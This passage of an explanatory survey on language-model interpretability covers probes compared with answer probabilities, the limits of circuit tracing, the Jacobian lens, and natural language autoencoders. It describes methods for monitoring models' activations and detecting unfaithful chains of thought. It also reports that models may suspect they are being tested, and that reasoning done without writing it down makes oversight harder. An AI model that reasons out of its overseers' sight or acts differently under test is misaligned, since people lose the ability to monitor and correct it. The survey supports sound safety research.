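The probes were more accurate on all three sets of questions. These are the results for GPT-J, including a weighted average of the two methods:

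| Questions | Answer probabilities | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident each method was. They use "confabulation" when the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure, and "heterogeneity" when the two methods do well on different questions. They reserve "deception" for when the model is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, though they don't claim the model intended to deceive. Cases of deception were rare on BoolQ and SciQ.

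Confident errors were common only on CREAK, where the answers taken from the probabilities were no more accurate than coin flips. The researchers used a single prompt for each set of questions and think a better one would have changed the results, especially on CREAK. The confident errors there may therefore reflect the prompt more than hidden knowledge.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to calibration. The probes' confidence matched their accuracy well, while the models' answer probabilities were poorly calibrated except on SciQ. Calibration can't fully explain the probes' higher accuracy, since recalibration doesn't change which of two answers ranks first. But it explains many apparent contradictions, in which a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95 and the probe only slightly favours the right one.

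The probes also had an unfair advantage because they learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers beat the probe's by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

Adding the answer probabilities to the probe raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ by almost two points. This is further evidence against the idea that the probe reads what the model "really" believes. If the activations held the truth in a form the probe could read and the output merely hid it, the probabilities shouldn't have helped.

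### What the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their tracing gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their published examples are successes, and even these explain only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved.

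The substitute for Claude's neurons had a reconstruction error of about 22%. In a smaller test model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of prompts, but these prompts were harder than average because the researchers left out tokens that the model predicted with high confidence. For any one prompt, the error terms correct the substitute so that its output is identical to the model's. The substitute could still reach that output by a different mechanism, just as Claude could reach 95 without carrying the 1.

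Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same changes in the substitute and in the original model. The effects were reasonably similar in the next layer, but the differences grew over later layers. They also give an example of how the substitute could mislead. With the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", an alternative substitute with separate features for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The main substitute merges repeated steps into one, which makes the diagram easier to read but would hide this reinforcement if it also occurs in the original model.

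Some researchers now doubt that a substitute is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that they can study most neurons directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons in open models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Studying neurons directly would avoid the errors of a substitute, but researchers would still have to show by intervention that a neuron has the function its label describes.

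### Activations turned into text

Newer tools translate activations into words, which are much quicker to read than a diagram of features. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. To do this, it measures how small changes at one layer affect the final layer and averages the results over many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report in the October 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates* that noisy measurements from some positions distort this average. Their version mostly discards these measurements and finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

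In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use the Jacobian lens to detect unfaithful reasoning. Their system, VERITAS, measures how strongly the activations point towards certain words at different layers and stages of a chain of thought. A simple classifier then labels the chain as faithful or unfaithful. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.749 with Qwen3 4B's activations and 0.737 with Llama 3.1 8B's, where guessing would score 0.5. The best alternative method scored 0.655 for Qwen and 0.644 for Llama.

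However, Qwen and Llama were given chains of thought that had already been written, many by other models such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their activations can't show what GPT-4o mini computed when it wrote the text, so in those cases VERITAS has learned to assess the text, not the computation behind it. In one of the two benchmarks, a chain that follows a misleading hint counts as faithful if it mentions using the hint, so the text alone is enough to judge it. The language models used as judges for comparison were also small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues recommend treating the system's output as a diagnostic tool, not as a true explanation of the model's behaviour.

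Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in whole paragraphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of a model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic says researchers can't check a description directly because they don't know what the activation encodes.

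The descriptions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations, so they contain a lot of information, but a description can be useful for reconstruction without being true. Some made false claims about the text the model had read, such as naming a king who wasn't mentioned in a passage about his dynasty. The general theme was usually right, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable.

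The researchers tested a description causally with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. With strong enough steering, the second line often ended in "mouse" or "house" instead. This worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines, but it shows that the description contained something relevant to what the model would write.

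The method can also suggest that a model suspects it is being tested, even if the model hasn't written that it does. Nobody can check such a suspicion directly, so the researchers looked at how often the descriptions mentioned testing. As expected, the descriptions mentioned it more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often after the researchers had made the tests more realistic.

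A description of an activation could also repeat the mistake in Claude's account of its addition. The describing model starts as a copy of the model under study, so it has learned from the same human explanations of arithmetic. If it wrote "carrying the 1" about an activation during 36 + 59, the phrase might come from the activation or from its own knowledge of how people add. Editing the description and steering with the result, as in the rabbit example, would help show which.

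Another approach is to train a model to answer questions about activations. *LatentQA* describes a decoder trained on activations paired with questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that such training works only when researchers already know something about what the activations contain, so the decoder has to generalise from a narrow set of cases.

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that the team has shifted its focus from fully understanding models' mechanisms to work that can improve safety sooner. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey says that improving, evaluating and deploying methods that monitor activations directly has become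 more urgent, because written reasoning may become less useful as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.
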